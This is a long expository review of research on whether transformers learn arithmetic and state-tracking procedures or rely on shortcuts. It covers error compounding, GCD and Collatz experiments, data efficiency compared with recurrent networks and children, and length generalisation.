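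The most direct evidence for matching comes from the graphs. For each test problem, Dziri and colleagues counted how often its partial calculations had appeared in training with the same digits. They had appeared significantly more often for problems the model solved than for those it got wrong. But someone learning a real procedure also does better on the steps they have practised most, so the correlation fits both accounts. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that, without access to GPT-3's internals, they could establish only correlations.

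When a model trained on worked steps was given four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size missing from that training, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed at least one error in the working. The model cannot have reached those answers simply by following the steps it wrote. Dziri and colleagues suggest that it had memorized many products in its original training, where answers are more common than working.

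### Guessing the ends of a product

Some digits of a product are much easier to guess than others. Dziri and colleagues measured this with relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about an output digit that disappears once certain input digits are known:

relative gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the input digits X. The last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product, a gain of 1. The factors' first digits give a gain of about 0.79 for the product's first digit, but their last digits give a gain of only about 0.1 for its tens digit. A model can therefore get the first and last digits of an answer right, or nearly right, without multiplying the numbers. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all produced answers that were partly correct in this way.

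The measure shows which patterns are available, but not which ones a model will use. The 2024 paper *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* found that Meta's Llama 2 models confidently gave the correct first digit of 592 × 392 = 232,064 but failed on the last digit, which requires only 2 × 2. No version of long multiplication would get the first digit right and the last one wrong.

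In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), models multiplying three- to five-digit numbers were most accurate on the first and last digits of the product and least accurate on the middle digits, and the gap widened as the numbers got longer. This pattern is consistent with guessing from the ends, but also with a model that multiplies properly and makes slips, because the middle columns are the hardest part of the procedure. In long multiplication of two five-digit numbers, the units column contains one product of two digits, while the middle column contains five, plus a carry.

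### When errors multiply

The second argument in *Faith and Fate* applies whether or not the model relies on pattern matching. If a calculation has n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets every step right is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
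| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A wrong step does not always spoil the answer, since a later accident may put it right. Dziri and colleagues allow for this in a chain where each step uses the result of the last. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, c the greatest chance that a wrong result becomes right again at the next step, and s_n the chance that the result is right after n steps. There are two ways to be right after step n. Either the previous result was right and the step succeeded, which has probability (1 − ε)s_{n−1}, or the previous result was wrong and the model recovered, which has probability at most c(1 − s_{n−1}). Adding these gives

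s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c)s_{n−1} + c

As the chain grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε). If recovery happens only by luck, c is much smaller than ε, and accuracy falls towards zero.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the values of ε and c. A model that checks its work recovers from errors more often than it would by luck. If ε is 1% and the model repairs a wrong result 9% of the time at each step, accuracy levels off at 0.09/0.10, or 90%. A very small ε can make the decay irrelevant in practice. With 99.9999% accuracy per step, a model completes a thousand steps without error 99.9% of the time. If a model has learned the step exactly, ε is zero and its accuracy does not decay. The theorem assumes a fixed error rate above zero, which is the point in dispute. Dziri and colleagues also note that their results cover any system that estimates the steps, so they don't identify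 a weakness specific to transformers.

The argument also holds when errors are not random. A corollary covers a model that adds perfectly but always gets one particular product wrong, such as a certain four-digit number times 7. The longer the other factor, the more likely it is to contain a 7 and so trigger the error. A nearly correct table probably fails on long problems in much this way, which is a reason to care about the last few errors in a model that scores 99%.

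The compounding and matching arguments are in tension, because in the first the model carries out the steps and sometimes makes a mistake, and in the second it skips them. A model may do some of each, but a fall in accuracy on longer problems is not by itself evidence of matching, since compounding errors would also cause it.

### Marcus on MathGLM

The same ambiguity affects Marcus's best-known example. *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presented MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter language model built for arithmetic, and reported almost 100% accuracy on multi-digit calculations. Its training set held 50 million records, each with one to nine operations broken down step by step.

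Marcus praised the tests but read the results as evidence against the MathGLM paper's title. MathGLM scored 85.16% on five-digit multiplication, compared with 5.43% for ChatGPT at the time, and its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew. A pocket calculator would score 100% throughout without any training. Marcus concluded that the model never worked out the algorithm, even with massive amounts of relevant data. The accuracy reported in a results table on the *MathGLM* project page is also below the headline claim, at 93.03% for the largest model and 61.21% for one with 10 million parameters.

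MathGLM had clearly not learned multiplication exactly, but it is less clear whether it was generalising by similarity. Its 50 million training records could have covered less than 1% of the 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers. The answers to similar problems also differ too much to be copied. In Marcus's example, 47,323 × 19,223 = 909,690,029. Raising the first number by 1 gives 909,709,252, which changes all of the last six digits. A model that answers 85% of such problems exactly must be using similarity between much smaller parts. If those parts are single-digit products and carries, a model that matches them correctly is doing long multiplication.

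The decline in accuracy with size is not conclusive evidence of shortcuts either, because a model that used the right method unreliably would also get worse as the numbers grew. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products. If errors in these products were independent and the only source of failure, 85.16% accuracy overall would mean about 99.4% accuracy on each product. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 products, so the same error rate would give 53% accuracy overall.

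Comparing MathGLM with a calculator shows how unreliable MathGLM was, but it does not test learning, because engineers wrote the calculator's algorithm. "Never" is also too strong for neural networks in general. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had learned an exact algorithm for modular addition from examples, although only for a small, fixed set of numbers.

### A list of divisors

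It is easier to judge what a model has learned when its wrong answers follow a known rule. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) found such a rule. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4. The standard procedure, Euclid's algorithm, replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller, and repeats until the remainder is zero.

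Charton trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of random pairs of numbers up to a million, written in different bases. A model using base 30 got 94.7% of unseen random pairs right. On a second test, with equal numbers of pairs for every GCD from 1 to 100, it could handle only 27 of them. A model can score well on random pairs without handling most GCDs because 61% of these pairs have a GCD of 1, and a GCD of k occurs in proportion to 1/k², so large ones are very rare.

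The model's answers, right and wrong, followed one rule. During training it acquires a list of divisors, and for any pair it gives the largest number on its list that divides both. In base 2, the list was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. These are easy to test for because a number written in base 2 is divisible by 2 if it ends in one zero, by 4 if it ends in two, and so on. Two examples show the rule at work:

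- For 8 and 12, the inputs are 1000 and 1100. Both end in at least two zeros, so the model answers 4, which is right.
- For 7 and 14, the inputs are 111 and 1110. The first does not end in a zero, so the model answers 1, although the GCD is 7.

Model size made almost no difference. In base 30, a model with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3%, and one with 714 million scored 93.4%. Changing the training distribution had a large effect. Charton first drew the numbers so that short ones were as common as long ones, which gave the model many simple pairs such as 6 and 9. Charton then made large GCDs more common, so that the frequency of a GCD k was proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The table shows how many of the first 100 GCDs the models got right.

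| Training pairs | Base 10 | Base 420 | Best base tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random numbers | 13 | 38 | 38 |
| More small numbers | 48 | 59 | 73 |
| More small numbers and more large GCDs | 65 | 88 | 91 |

The runs with altered distributions used about 300 million examples each. The models added small primes to their lists roughly in order, often suddenly. In one base-1000 run with uniformly random numbers, the loss was flat for about 100 rounds of 300,000 examples. Accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds.

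Making every GCD equally common in training cut the base-10 model's score on random pairs from 81% to 6% in a single round, while the number of GCDs it got right stayed at 14. The model still sorted pairs correctly by the divisors it could detect, but training no longer favored 1 as the answer for pairs with no detectable common divisor. So it answered 1 in one round, usually 19 in the next and 73 in the one after. A base-1000 model trained this way eventually got 95 of the 100 GCDs right, more than any model in the table, but it scored only 43% on pairs whose GCD is 1, and its answers no longer followed the rule.

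Sceptics can point out that none of these models found Euclid's algorithm, and that 95% accuracy made the base-30 model look more capable than it was, which Charton also notes. But the models learned a sieve that sorts pairs by one prime after another, rather than a vague resemblance to training examples. The sieve gives the exact answer for nearly every pair whose GCD is on the list, so someone who knows the list can predict which problems the model will get right. Charton also obtained similar results with two kinds of recurrent network, so the limitation is not specific to transformers.

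### Long Collatz steps

*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) applies the same approach to a calculation that contains loops. The Collatz rule halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. It is famous for the conjecture that repeating it always leads to 1. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. From 7, the odd rule gives 11, 17 and then 26, and one halving gives 13. From 13, the odd rule gives 20, and two halvings give 5.

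The arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to work out how many times to climb and how many times to halve. Both counts depend on the starting number's last binary digits. The number of climbing steps equals the number of 1s at the end, so 7 (111 in binary) takes three and 13 (1101) takes one. Charton and Narayanan proved that the digits further to the left determine the number of halvings.

In one study, researchers trained 56 small transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million pairs with odd starting numbers up to a trillion. The best bases, 24, 16 and 32, reached 99.7% exact-match accuracy. Base 11 reached 37% and base 3 reached 25%. Even bases generally did better, and those divisible by 8 did best, because a number's last few digits in these bases determine its last few binary digits.

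Accuracy rose in jumps, through nearly the same levels in every base, because the models learned one combination of loop lengths at a time. The base-3 model solved only the quarter of odd numbers that need one climb and one halving. The base-11 model also solved the eighth that need two climbs and one halving, so it reached 37.5%. Accuracy within a combination was almost always above 95% or below 1%. The models in bases 15 and 17 both scored about 81%, and on 98% of test numbers they were either both right or both wrong.

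The errors were just as regular. In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by a small power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8. In these cases the model had climbed correctly but halved too few times, stopping at the largest number of halvings it had learned for that climb. By this pattern, the base-11 model would answer 10 for the number 13, where the right answer is 5. When the correct climb was too long, models usually used the longest climb they had learned and then halved once. On average, these patterns accounted for 97% of errors.

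From this, Charton and Narayanan conclude both that the models do not rely on shortcuts and that they have not learned a general algorithm. Both can be true if a shortcut means a superficial statistical trick. But if it means any rule that fails on some valid inputs, even the best models learned one. The base-24 model never solved a number that needed 11 or more climbing steps. Only about one in a thousand numbers needs that many, so these failures barely affect accuracy on a random test. Yet the model had learned the arithmetic of the procedure and lacked only the ability to continue its loops for as long as necessary. This is far more than it could have learned from similarity between examples.

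The network's fixed number of layers cannot fully explain the limit on loop length, because the same network reached different limits in different bases. The rarity of long climbs in the training set might also explain the limit. When the training set included as many long climbs as short ones, up to 16, the base-24 model rose from 99.7% to 100% after rounding, while almost every odd-base model fell close to zero. It is unexplained how the odd-base models sort numbers by their binary endings at all. When Charton and Narayanan trained transformers only to convert numbers between bases, just 8 of 108 models reached 98%, all in easy cases such as base 4 to base 8.

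### Learning digits in the wrong order

The order in which transformers learn digits during training is further evidence that they learn shortcuts. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000. A person adds the units first, because the carries move left. The transformers learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. They learned in this order even when they had to write the units first, which slowed learning in this setting. Transformers trained to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit learned the digits at both ends of the answer first, then those further in.

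Zhao and colleagues attribute the order in which the model learns the digits to correlations in the data. If one of the four numbers starts with 9, the total is likely to be large, so a model can improve its guess of the thousands digit from that one input. The units digit of one number gives no information about the units digit of the total unless the model also considers the other three units digits. Knowing the carry into the next column restores a correlation the model can use. To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit. The model then never did better than chance on the other three digits of the answer, although column addition would still have produced them correctly. Leaving the thousands digit correct but excluding it from the loss had the same effect.

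This is strong evidence that the models did not learn by the school method, but an unusual route can still lead to a correct rule. Zhao and colleagues tested addition models that had finished learning on sums that are rare in random data. When every column produced the largest possible carry, accuracy was 99.99% for two numbers, 99.48% for three and 95.17% for four. On totals within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, where a small error can change every digit, accuracy was between 95% and 98%. A model relying on rough correlations would do badly on both tests. But all the numbers had at most three digits, so the tests do not show whether the rule extends to longer ones.

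Sorting gave a worse result. A model trained to sort four numbers drawn at random from 0 to 9,999 was perfect on similar lists but scored below 10% on lists such as 15, 4, 5303, 920, in which every number has a different length. This is a clear example of a shortcut, and the training distribution largely explains it. Nine-tenths of the numbers in that range have four digits, so only about two lists in 100,000 contain four different lengths.

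Training on as many three-digit as four-digit numbers, and on more numbers that start alike, reduced the error rate to 1.7% on lists of the same kind. But the model still sometimes mixed up digits from different numbers, such as by turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. It made such errors on 6.6% of lists in which sorting two numbers by their second digits and by their last digits would give opposite orders, compared with 3.6% when the orders agreed. A procedure that sorts column by column would have stopped at the second digit and never used the last.

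## The case that transformers can learn procedures but need too much data

Zhao and colleagues cut their sorting model's errors by changing the lists it trained on. Results like this fit the third view, that the main problem is the amount of data transformers need. Whether that amount is too large depends on what it is compared with. Researchers have compared transformers with recurrent networks given the same data, tasks that combine several parts with the parts alone, and models with people.

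### Keeping a running total

The largest set of measurements comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues, who carried out more than 200,000 training runs. In their main task, the input is a list of n whole numbers from 0 to m − 1, and the answer is their sum on a clock with m hours:

y = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) mod m

The number m is the modulus. With modulus 5, the list 2 1 0 3 4 adds up to 10, so the answer is 0. The obvious procedure is to keep a running total modulo m, adding each number in turn. The total has only m possible values, so a table of m × m entries covers every step. The table has 25 entries for modulus 5 and four for modulus 2. Researchers call such tasks state tracking, because the solver has to keep one piece of information up to date while reading.

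When the modulus is 2, the problem is called parity. The list is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Parity is easy to compute but very hard to guess. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, so every training example that differs from a string by one digit has the opposite answer. Someone who knows only nine of ten random digits can do no better than chance.

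Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their models in three ways. In final-answer training, the model had to give only the sum. With worked steps, it read the whole list before writing out every running total, which for 2 1 0 3 4 are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. With aligned steps, it had to give each running total as soon as it read the matching number. They compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent networks. One was an LSTM, a standard design from 1997. The other was a Dense-SSM, which turns each input into a matrix and multiplies its internal state by that matrix.

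The search for N* began with the largest possible training set, which was either every available list or 16 million lists, the most a model could see in 250,000 steps of 64 examples each. If every version of the model failed, the task counted as not learned. Otherwise the search moved to a set a thousand times smaller, then narrowed the gap between the sizes that failed and those that succeeded. The table shows N* for parity with final-answer training on strings of a single length.

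| Network | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19 | 364 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM | 14 | 101 | 252 | 309 |
| Dense-SSM | 13 | 58 | 33 | 70 |

The transformer needed 364 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten zeros and ones, more than a third, to learn a rule with four table entries. The recurrent networks needed far fewer. The LSTM learned parity for all lengths up to 30 from 54 of the more than two billion possible strings.

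At length 20, the transformer failed even though its training set held nearly all of the million or so possible strings. It trained on each string in the set about 15 times before reaching the step limit. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain the failure. More likely, gradient descent did not find the rule within the step limit.

Two other papers report similar difficulties. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), a transformer trained to track the order of three objects fitted its training sequences but failed on unseen ones, while two recurrent designs learned the task. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers did not fully learn the most general class of state-tracking problems, even at the lengths used in training. Models also did worse on problems that were more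 sensitive to small changes in the input, and parity is an extreme case of such sensitivity.

### When the running totals are visible

Intermediate results made the task much easier, but the transformer and the recurrent networks benefited from different formats. For modulus 5 with lists of up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed about 1,700 lists with worked steps and 2 million with aligned steps. The LSTM needed about 68,000 with worked steps and only 80 with aligned steps.

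The difference comes from what information each network can use at each step. A transformer that writes its running totals after the list can read the last total and add the next number. In the aligned format, its outputs do not become inputs, so it must compute each total from the original numbers in a single pass through its layers. A recurrent network holds the running total in its internal state, so aligned steps suit it. But if it has to write the totals after reading the list, it must first store the whole list in a state of fixed size.

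A fair comparison therefore gives each network its best format. For modulus 5 and lengths up to 20, the transformer then needed 1,700 lists, the LSTM 80 and the Dense-SSM 10. Ten such lists contain about 110 running totals, and it takes 95 random draws on average to see every entry in a 25-entry table. The Dense-SSM therefore needed about as much data as it takes to fill in the table, while the transformer's lists contained about 19,000 running totals.

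The recurrent networks did not always do better than the transformer. The next table compares N* at modulus 100 for a two-layer transformer trained on worked steps and recurrent networks trained on aligned steps.

| Network | Lengths up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6,800 | 20,300 | 33,600 | 209,200 |
| LSTM | 13,300 | 19,400 | 24,300 | 28,500 |
| Dense-SSM | 16,100 | 10,200 | 6,700 | 6,000 |

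On the shortest lists, the transformer needed about half as much data as the other models. As the lists grew longer, the amount it needed rose about thirtyfold, while the amount the Dense-SSM needed fell by more than half. A longer list contains more running totals and so more information about the table, but only the Dense-SSM needed fewer lists as a result.

The transformer also seems to have learned more than a table of separate entries. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the six-layer model only on lists of five numbers, it needed about 2,500 lists for modulus 100. These lists contain about 10,000 additions, as many as there are entries in the addition table, but random sampling would leave about 37% of the entries unseen, or 14% if seeing a + b also counts as seeing b + a. The transformer must have inferred many entries from the others, as the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed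 did. This suggests that when list lengths varied, the transformer needed most of its data to handle the different lengths rather than to learn addition.

### Learning each length separately

A transformer trained on worked steps for modulus 5 needed only 34 lists if all of them had exactly 30 numbers. To handle every length up to 30, it needed about 1,700. Ebrahimi and colleagues measure this effect with a sharing factor, written κ (kappa):

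κ = (N*_2 + N*_3 + … + N*_L) / N*_joint

The numerator is the total number of examples needed to train a separate model for each length from 2 to L. The denominator is the number that one model needs to learn all of these lengths together. A κ well above 1 means that training on one length helps with the others, as it should if the model has learned a single step that it can repeat. A κ of about 1 means that learning the lengths together saves no examples.

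With worked steps and modulus 5, one transformer needed about 1,100 lists to learn all nine lengths up to 10. κ was 0.28, so nine separate models, one per length, needed only about 310 lists in total, or about 34 each. Joint training took 3.6 times as much data because the different lengths interfered with each other. An LSTM with aligned steps needed 95 lists for length 5 alone, 70 for length 10 alone, and only 107 for all lengths up to 10.

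Some of the interference may come from finding the next number rather than adding it. To write the third running total, the transformer has to look up the third number in the list. That number is always the same distance back if every list has ten numbers, but the distance changes when list lengths vary. But this can only be part of the explanation, because κ was also about 1 or lower in the other two formats, which do not require this lookup.

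In another set of runs, the transformer carried over little from one length to the next. The training sets in these runs included all the available strings of one length before any longer ones. For parity with worked steps and lengths up to 10, the transformer needed 824 strings. About 820 strings of length 9 or less were available for training, so it succeeded only once its training set included strings of length 10. For lengths up to 20, it needed about a million, again roughly the number of shorter strings. An LSTM with aligned steps needed seven strings, none longer than three digits.

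The sharing factor κ also tracked length generalisation. Networks with a κ well above 1 stayed accurate on lists twice as long as any in training, while those with a κ of 1 or less did not. The same pattern held within the LSTM alone, so the difference between transformers and recurrent networks does not fully explain it. The LSTM had a high κ and handled longer lists when trained with aligned steps, but had a κ of about 1 and failed on longer lists when trained with worked steps. The link rests on only a few combinations of network and format, but it makes sense, since a step that works at every length should both reduce the data needed and extend to longer lists.

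Transformers based on two newer designs, Llama 3 and Pythia, gave similar results. Results were also similar on a second task, combining rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the steps matters. Mamba, a more recent relative of recurrent networks, shared slightly more than the transformer in two of the three formats, but much less than the LSTM.

Several features of the experiments could make the transformer look worse than it is. The step limit was only about a quarter of the number of steps modular division took in *Grokking*. Ebrahimi and colleagues do not list weight decay among their settings, although Power and colleagues found that it sharply reduced the data needed. And if a model failed on the largest training set, Ebrahimi and colleagues did not try a smaller one with more repetition.

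Other choices made the task easier. The best of 15 versions counted as the result. The worked-steps test also supplied the correct earlier totals, so a model never had to build on its own mistakes.

All the networks were also small and had no earlier training. *Scaffolding learning* describes training a much larger, pretrained language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on the four arithmetic operations. The model reached 75% accuracy after 100,000 examples and 94% after 450,000, so it still needed many examples despite its size and earlier training. But its task was different, so these results can't show how N* changes with size. It is also unknown whether the pattern Ebrahimi and colleagues found extends to realistic tasks, such as following the execution of a program.

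### The cost of combining known parts

If transformers learn real procedures, a model that already knows the steps should need few examples to learn how they fit together. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, tested this with four combined tasks. They trained a 150-million-parameter transformer of the LLaMA design from scratch on each combined task and its sub-tasks at the same time, and set out four hypotheses about the cost:

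- **H1:** The combined task takes a small, fixed number of examples.
- **H2:** It takes fewer examples than the hardest sub-task.
- **H3:** It takes fewer examples than all the sub-tasks together.
- **H4:** It takes more than that.

One task is a pointer-following puzzle. In the sequence "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql", the solver starts at the first word, ab, and writes down its right-hand neighbour, xy. It then moves to the word that begins with the last two letters of the current word, here ab4fq, and writes down that word's neighbour, wv7ql. No word begins with fq, so the puzzle ends. Real sequences contain dozens of words, including decoys that make the neighbours appear to form their own chain.

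To write each new word, the model can look left from the last word it wrote, follow the pointer, then look right. Three sub-tasks teach these moves: copying a sequence backwards, following pointers, and copying a sequence forwards. A fourth requires the model to output both the matched words and their neighbours.

The second task also involves following pointers, but the model must give the chain in reverse order and calculate a number for each word. In the third, the model must find the largest sum it can make from a list of numbers without choosing two neighbours. The fourth is multiplication, with single-digit multiplication and addition as sub-tasks. The model learned the sub-tasks needed for each combined task almost perfectly.

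| Combined task | Sub-task examples | Smaller training set for the combined task | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointers with neighbours | 200,000 | 0% with 100,000 | 97% with 1 million |
| Pointers in reverse | 230,000 | 30% with 230,000 | 91% with 1.5 million |
| Largest sum | 25,000 | 68% with 25,000 | 99% with 200,000 |
| Multiplication | 200,000 | 65% with 200,000 | 77% with 1.6 million |

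All four tasks fit H4 best. Thomm and colleagues estimate that the first task needs roughly ten times as much data as its sub-tasks. This is correct for the three basic sub-tasks, which together used 100,000 examples, but the ratio is five when the fourth sub-task is included. These data sizes are much coarser measures than N*, because the researchers tried only a few amounts of data, with one run for each mixture.

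Learning the sub-tasks saved little or no data. With 500,000 examples of the neighbour task, the model scored 93% if it also trained on the sub-tasks and 74% if it did not, but with 750,000 examples it scored 95% with the sub-tasks and 98% without them. Learning the whole task first worked better. After learning the neighbour task, a model reached 92% on the fourth sub-task with only 8,000 examples, and 99% with 50,000. Training on the whole task had evidently taught it some of the parts.

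But H3 sets a demanding standard. The sub-tasks show the result of each move, while the combined task hides two of the three moves behind every word of the answer. Thomm and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving a smaller model, with 28 million parameters, extra training signals at two of its middle layers, indicating which words it should have found so far. It scored 98% after 300,000 examples, while the larger model without the signals still scored zero. Much of the data is therefore needed to discover the hidden moves, even when the model has practised each of them elsewhere.

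Thomm and colleagues also built a search program that learned the neighbour task from a single example. The program had operations such as "match", "left" and "right" built in and only had to find their correct order. Its single example is a useful lower limit on the data needed, like the 120 sums from which an ideal learner would work out the addition table, but it does not mean that a network without those operations should need only one example.

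To test H1, the researchers gave GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro the neighbour task with eight solved examples. Both scored zero, even when the prompt described the task or showed the steps. GPT-4 reached 19% when it could write and run code. OpenAI's newer o1-preview also failed to work out the task from examples alone, but scored 70% with a description and worked steps. So even in 2024, not every large model failed when given explicit instructions.

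### A theorem about hidden searches

Thomm and colleagues also prove that for any number k, there are families of tasks for which a network trained by gradient descent needs about n^k times as much data as the best possible learner, where n measures the difficulty of the task.

In the proof, the only training example is a long logical formula with exactly one solution, labelled as solvable. At test time, the learner must give the value of each variable in that solution. A learner that takes the time to solve the formula can answer every test question from that one example. If a network could also learn the answers from a few examples in a short training run, training it would be a fast way to solve such formulas. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast way exists. Another version of the proof, with training and test problems drawn in the same way, relies instead on the security of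 RSA encryption.

The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first is that P ≠ NP, which implies that no method solves all such formulas in a time that grows only as a power of their length. This is enough for a gap of n^k. Thomm and colleagues also use a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, but this gap does not depend on it.

The second assumption is that a network memorizes its training examples quickly and learns nothing useful afterwards. Grokking is a clear exception, since the network that Nanda and colleagues studied developed its general method after memorizing the training problems. The theorem also applies only to tasks that contain a hard search. Thomm and colleagues argue that choosing among many known operations can become such a search. Parity and column addition don't contain a hard search, so the theorem does not explain why they need so much data.

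### An experiment in which combining was cheap

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reports a much more favourable result. It used 20 functions, each of which replaces every symbol in a six-symbol string according to a fixed table. The input named at most one function from each of five groups, and the model had to apply them in order. With four functions per group plus the option of doing nothing, there were 5^5 = 3,125 combinations. A transformer trained on 30 to 100 of them, with the result of each step shown, applied all 3,125 almost perfectly.

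These counts are of combinations, not examples, so they are not comparable with those of Thomm and colleagues. The training set always held 100,000 examples, or at least 1,000 per combination in a set of 100. The experiment does show that a transformer trained on a few combinations can apply what it learned to thousands of others.

The model also had less to discover in this task. The input named the function for each step, and the model wrote down each result before going on, so it only had to look up and apply one function at a time. When it had to give the final answer alone, it failed on new combinations even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125.

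They attribute the failure to the order of the layers. If a model applies function F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can compute F and then G in one pass, but not G and then F. To handle both orders, it needs copies of both functions in several layers, and it learns these copies only if the training set is varied enough. Writing out the steps avoids this problem because the model can use the same layers again to apply each function in turn.

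The order of the layers mattered less when the two functions changed different things, one replacing the symbols and the other rearranging their positions. The model then needed only 250 of the 625 combinations to handle the rest, without written steps.

A model trained only on single functions did not learn to combine them, and Thomm and colleagues similarly found that practice on sub-tasks contributed little. Transformers seem to need examples of combinations, and they need far fewer when those examples show the intermediate results.

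Recurrent networks did badly on this task. LSTMs trained on 50 combinations with the steps shown often scored close to 100% on those combinations, but at most 28.8% on new ones. Each step requires looking back at the list of functions, which is easy with attention but hard with a fixed-size state. The LSTM had the same weakness in the running-total task when it had to write its steps after reading the whole list. Which architecture needs less data therefore depends on whether the task mainly requires updating one value or looking things up.

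### Children and networks

Thomm and colleagues also compare their model with a person, estimating that the million examples for the neighbour task contain about six times as many tokens as the words a typical 13-year-old has heard. But their tokens are single characters. The examples average about 650 characters, or 650 million in total. Most words in the puzzle have five characters and a space, so the training set holds about 110 million words, roughly as many as the child has heard. Even the corrected ratio is little evidence of how efficiently either learns, because it compares everything the child has heard with training on a single puzzle.

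Records of students' practice give a more relevant figure. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analyzed more than a million observations from 27 datasets. Students needed about seven practice attempts on average to reach an 80% chance of getting one small component of a skill right. That is far fewer than the 364 strings that the transformer needed for parity, but the students had already had lectures or readings, and the seven attempts only raised their accuracy from 65% to 80%. They didn't start from nothing or end with a rule that never fails. The study also covers skills other than arithmetic.

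Its main finding was that students differed a great deal in what they knew at the start but much less in how fast they improved. Stronger students needed about four attempts and weaker ones more than 13, mostly because the stronger ones knew more at the start. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found strong support for the similar learning rates in a large and varied sample. If earlier knowledge explains most of the difference in how much practice two students need, it could also explain much of the difference between a student and a network that starts with random parameters.

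A child learning column addition knows that digits stand for amounts, can count, and has a teacher who explains when to carry. The transformers in these experiments had none of this. In the model that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained, the number 3 was an arbitrary symbol with no connection to 2 or 4. A closer comparison to the model would be a person who sees lists of unfamiliar symbols, each followed by one more symbol, and has to find the rule without being told that it involves addition. Neither Ebrahimi and colleagues nor Thomm and colleagues tested people this way. A pretrained model would also be a closer comparison to a child, although pretraining requires data too.

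Children also depend on the problems they practise. Tian, Braithwaite and Siegler examined three leading American textbook series and found the same imbalances in all three. For example, addition and subtraction problems more often involved two decimals than a decimal and a whole number. The researchers link this mix of problems to how students learn decimal arithmetic. *A Unified Model of Arithmetic* describes a computer model of children's learning that trained on the arithmetic problems in one textbook series, from first to sixth grade. Six years of textbook problems are a more realistic measure of how much arithmetic a child practises than all the words the child has heard.

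The comparison with recurrent networks is fairer in this respect, because both kinds of network start with random parameters and learn from the same problems. But a recurrent network applies the same update at each step, as computing a running total requires, so it does not have to learn this repetition from examples.

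## Does the learned procedure still work on longer problems?

Longer problems directly test whether a transformer has learned one step that it can repeat. Ordinary transformers usually fail this test, even on addition. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide addition into finding the digits with the same place value and adding them to the incoming carry. They identify finding the digits as the main difficulty. Adding them involves only 200 possible cases, however long the numbers are.

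### How digits get misaligned

In a sum of two three-digit numbers, such as 478+256, digits of equal place value always stand four positions apart. With two four-digit numbers, they stand five apart. Suppose a model learned from three-digit sums to look four positions back from each digit of the second number. On 1478+3256, it would pair the digits like this:

| Digit of 3256 | Correct partner, five back | Partner found four back |
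|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | + |

A model trained on sums of several lengths learns the distance between matching digits for each of those lengths, but the distance is always different at the next length. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that models trained on sums of up to ten digits often made this error on 11-digit sums, using digits next to the ones they should have added. Writing each pair of digits side by side in the question did not help, because the models then made the same mistake with positions in the answer.

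Longer problems also contain positions that the model has never seen. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) proposes numbering the symbols in each training string with random numbers, in increasing order, from the whole range needed for testing. A string of three symbols might get the positions 4, 17 and 31, so even short strings train the model on high position numbers.

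Transformers can also fail when every position is familiar but the distance between related symbols is new. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept the input at 256 symbols and changed only that distance. They trained models to copy ten symbols after a delay of 15 to 25 positions. Accuracy was high for those delays but fell for others. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but the range of new delays the models could handle grew more slowly than the range they had trained on.

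The type of positional encoding made a large difference. RoPE, which is standard in current language models, did worst. It rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. Models with no positional encoding did best. They can still work out the order of the symbols because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

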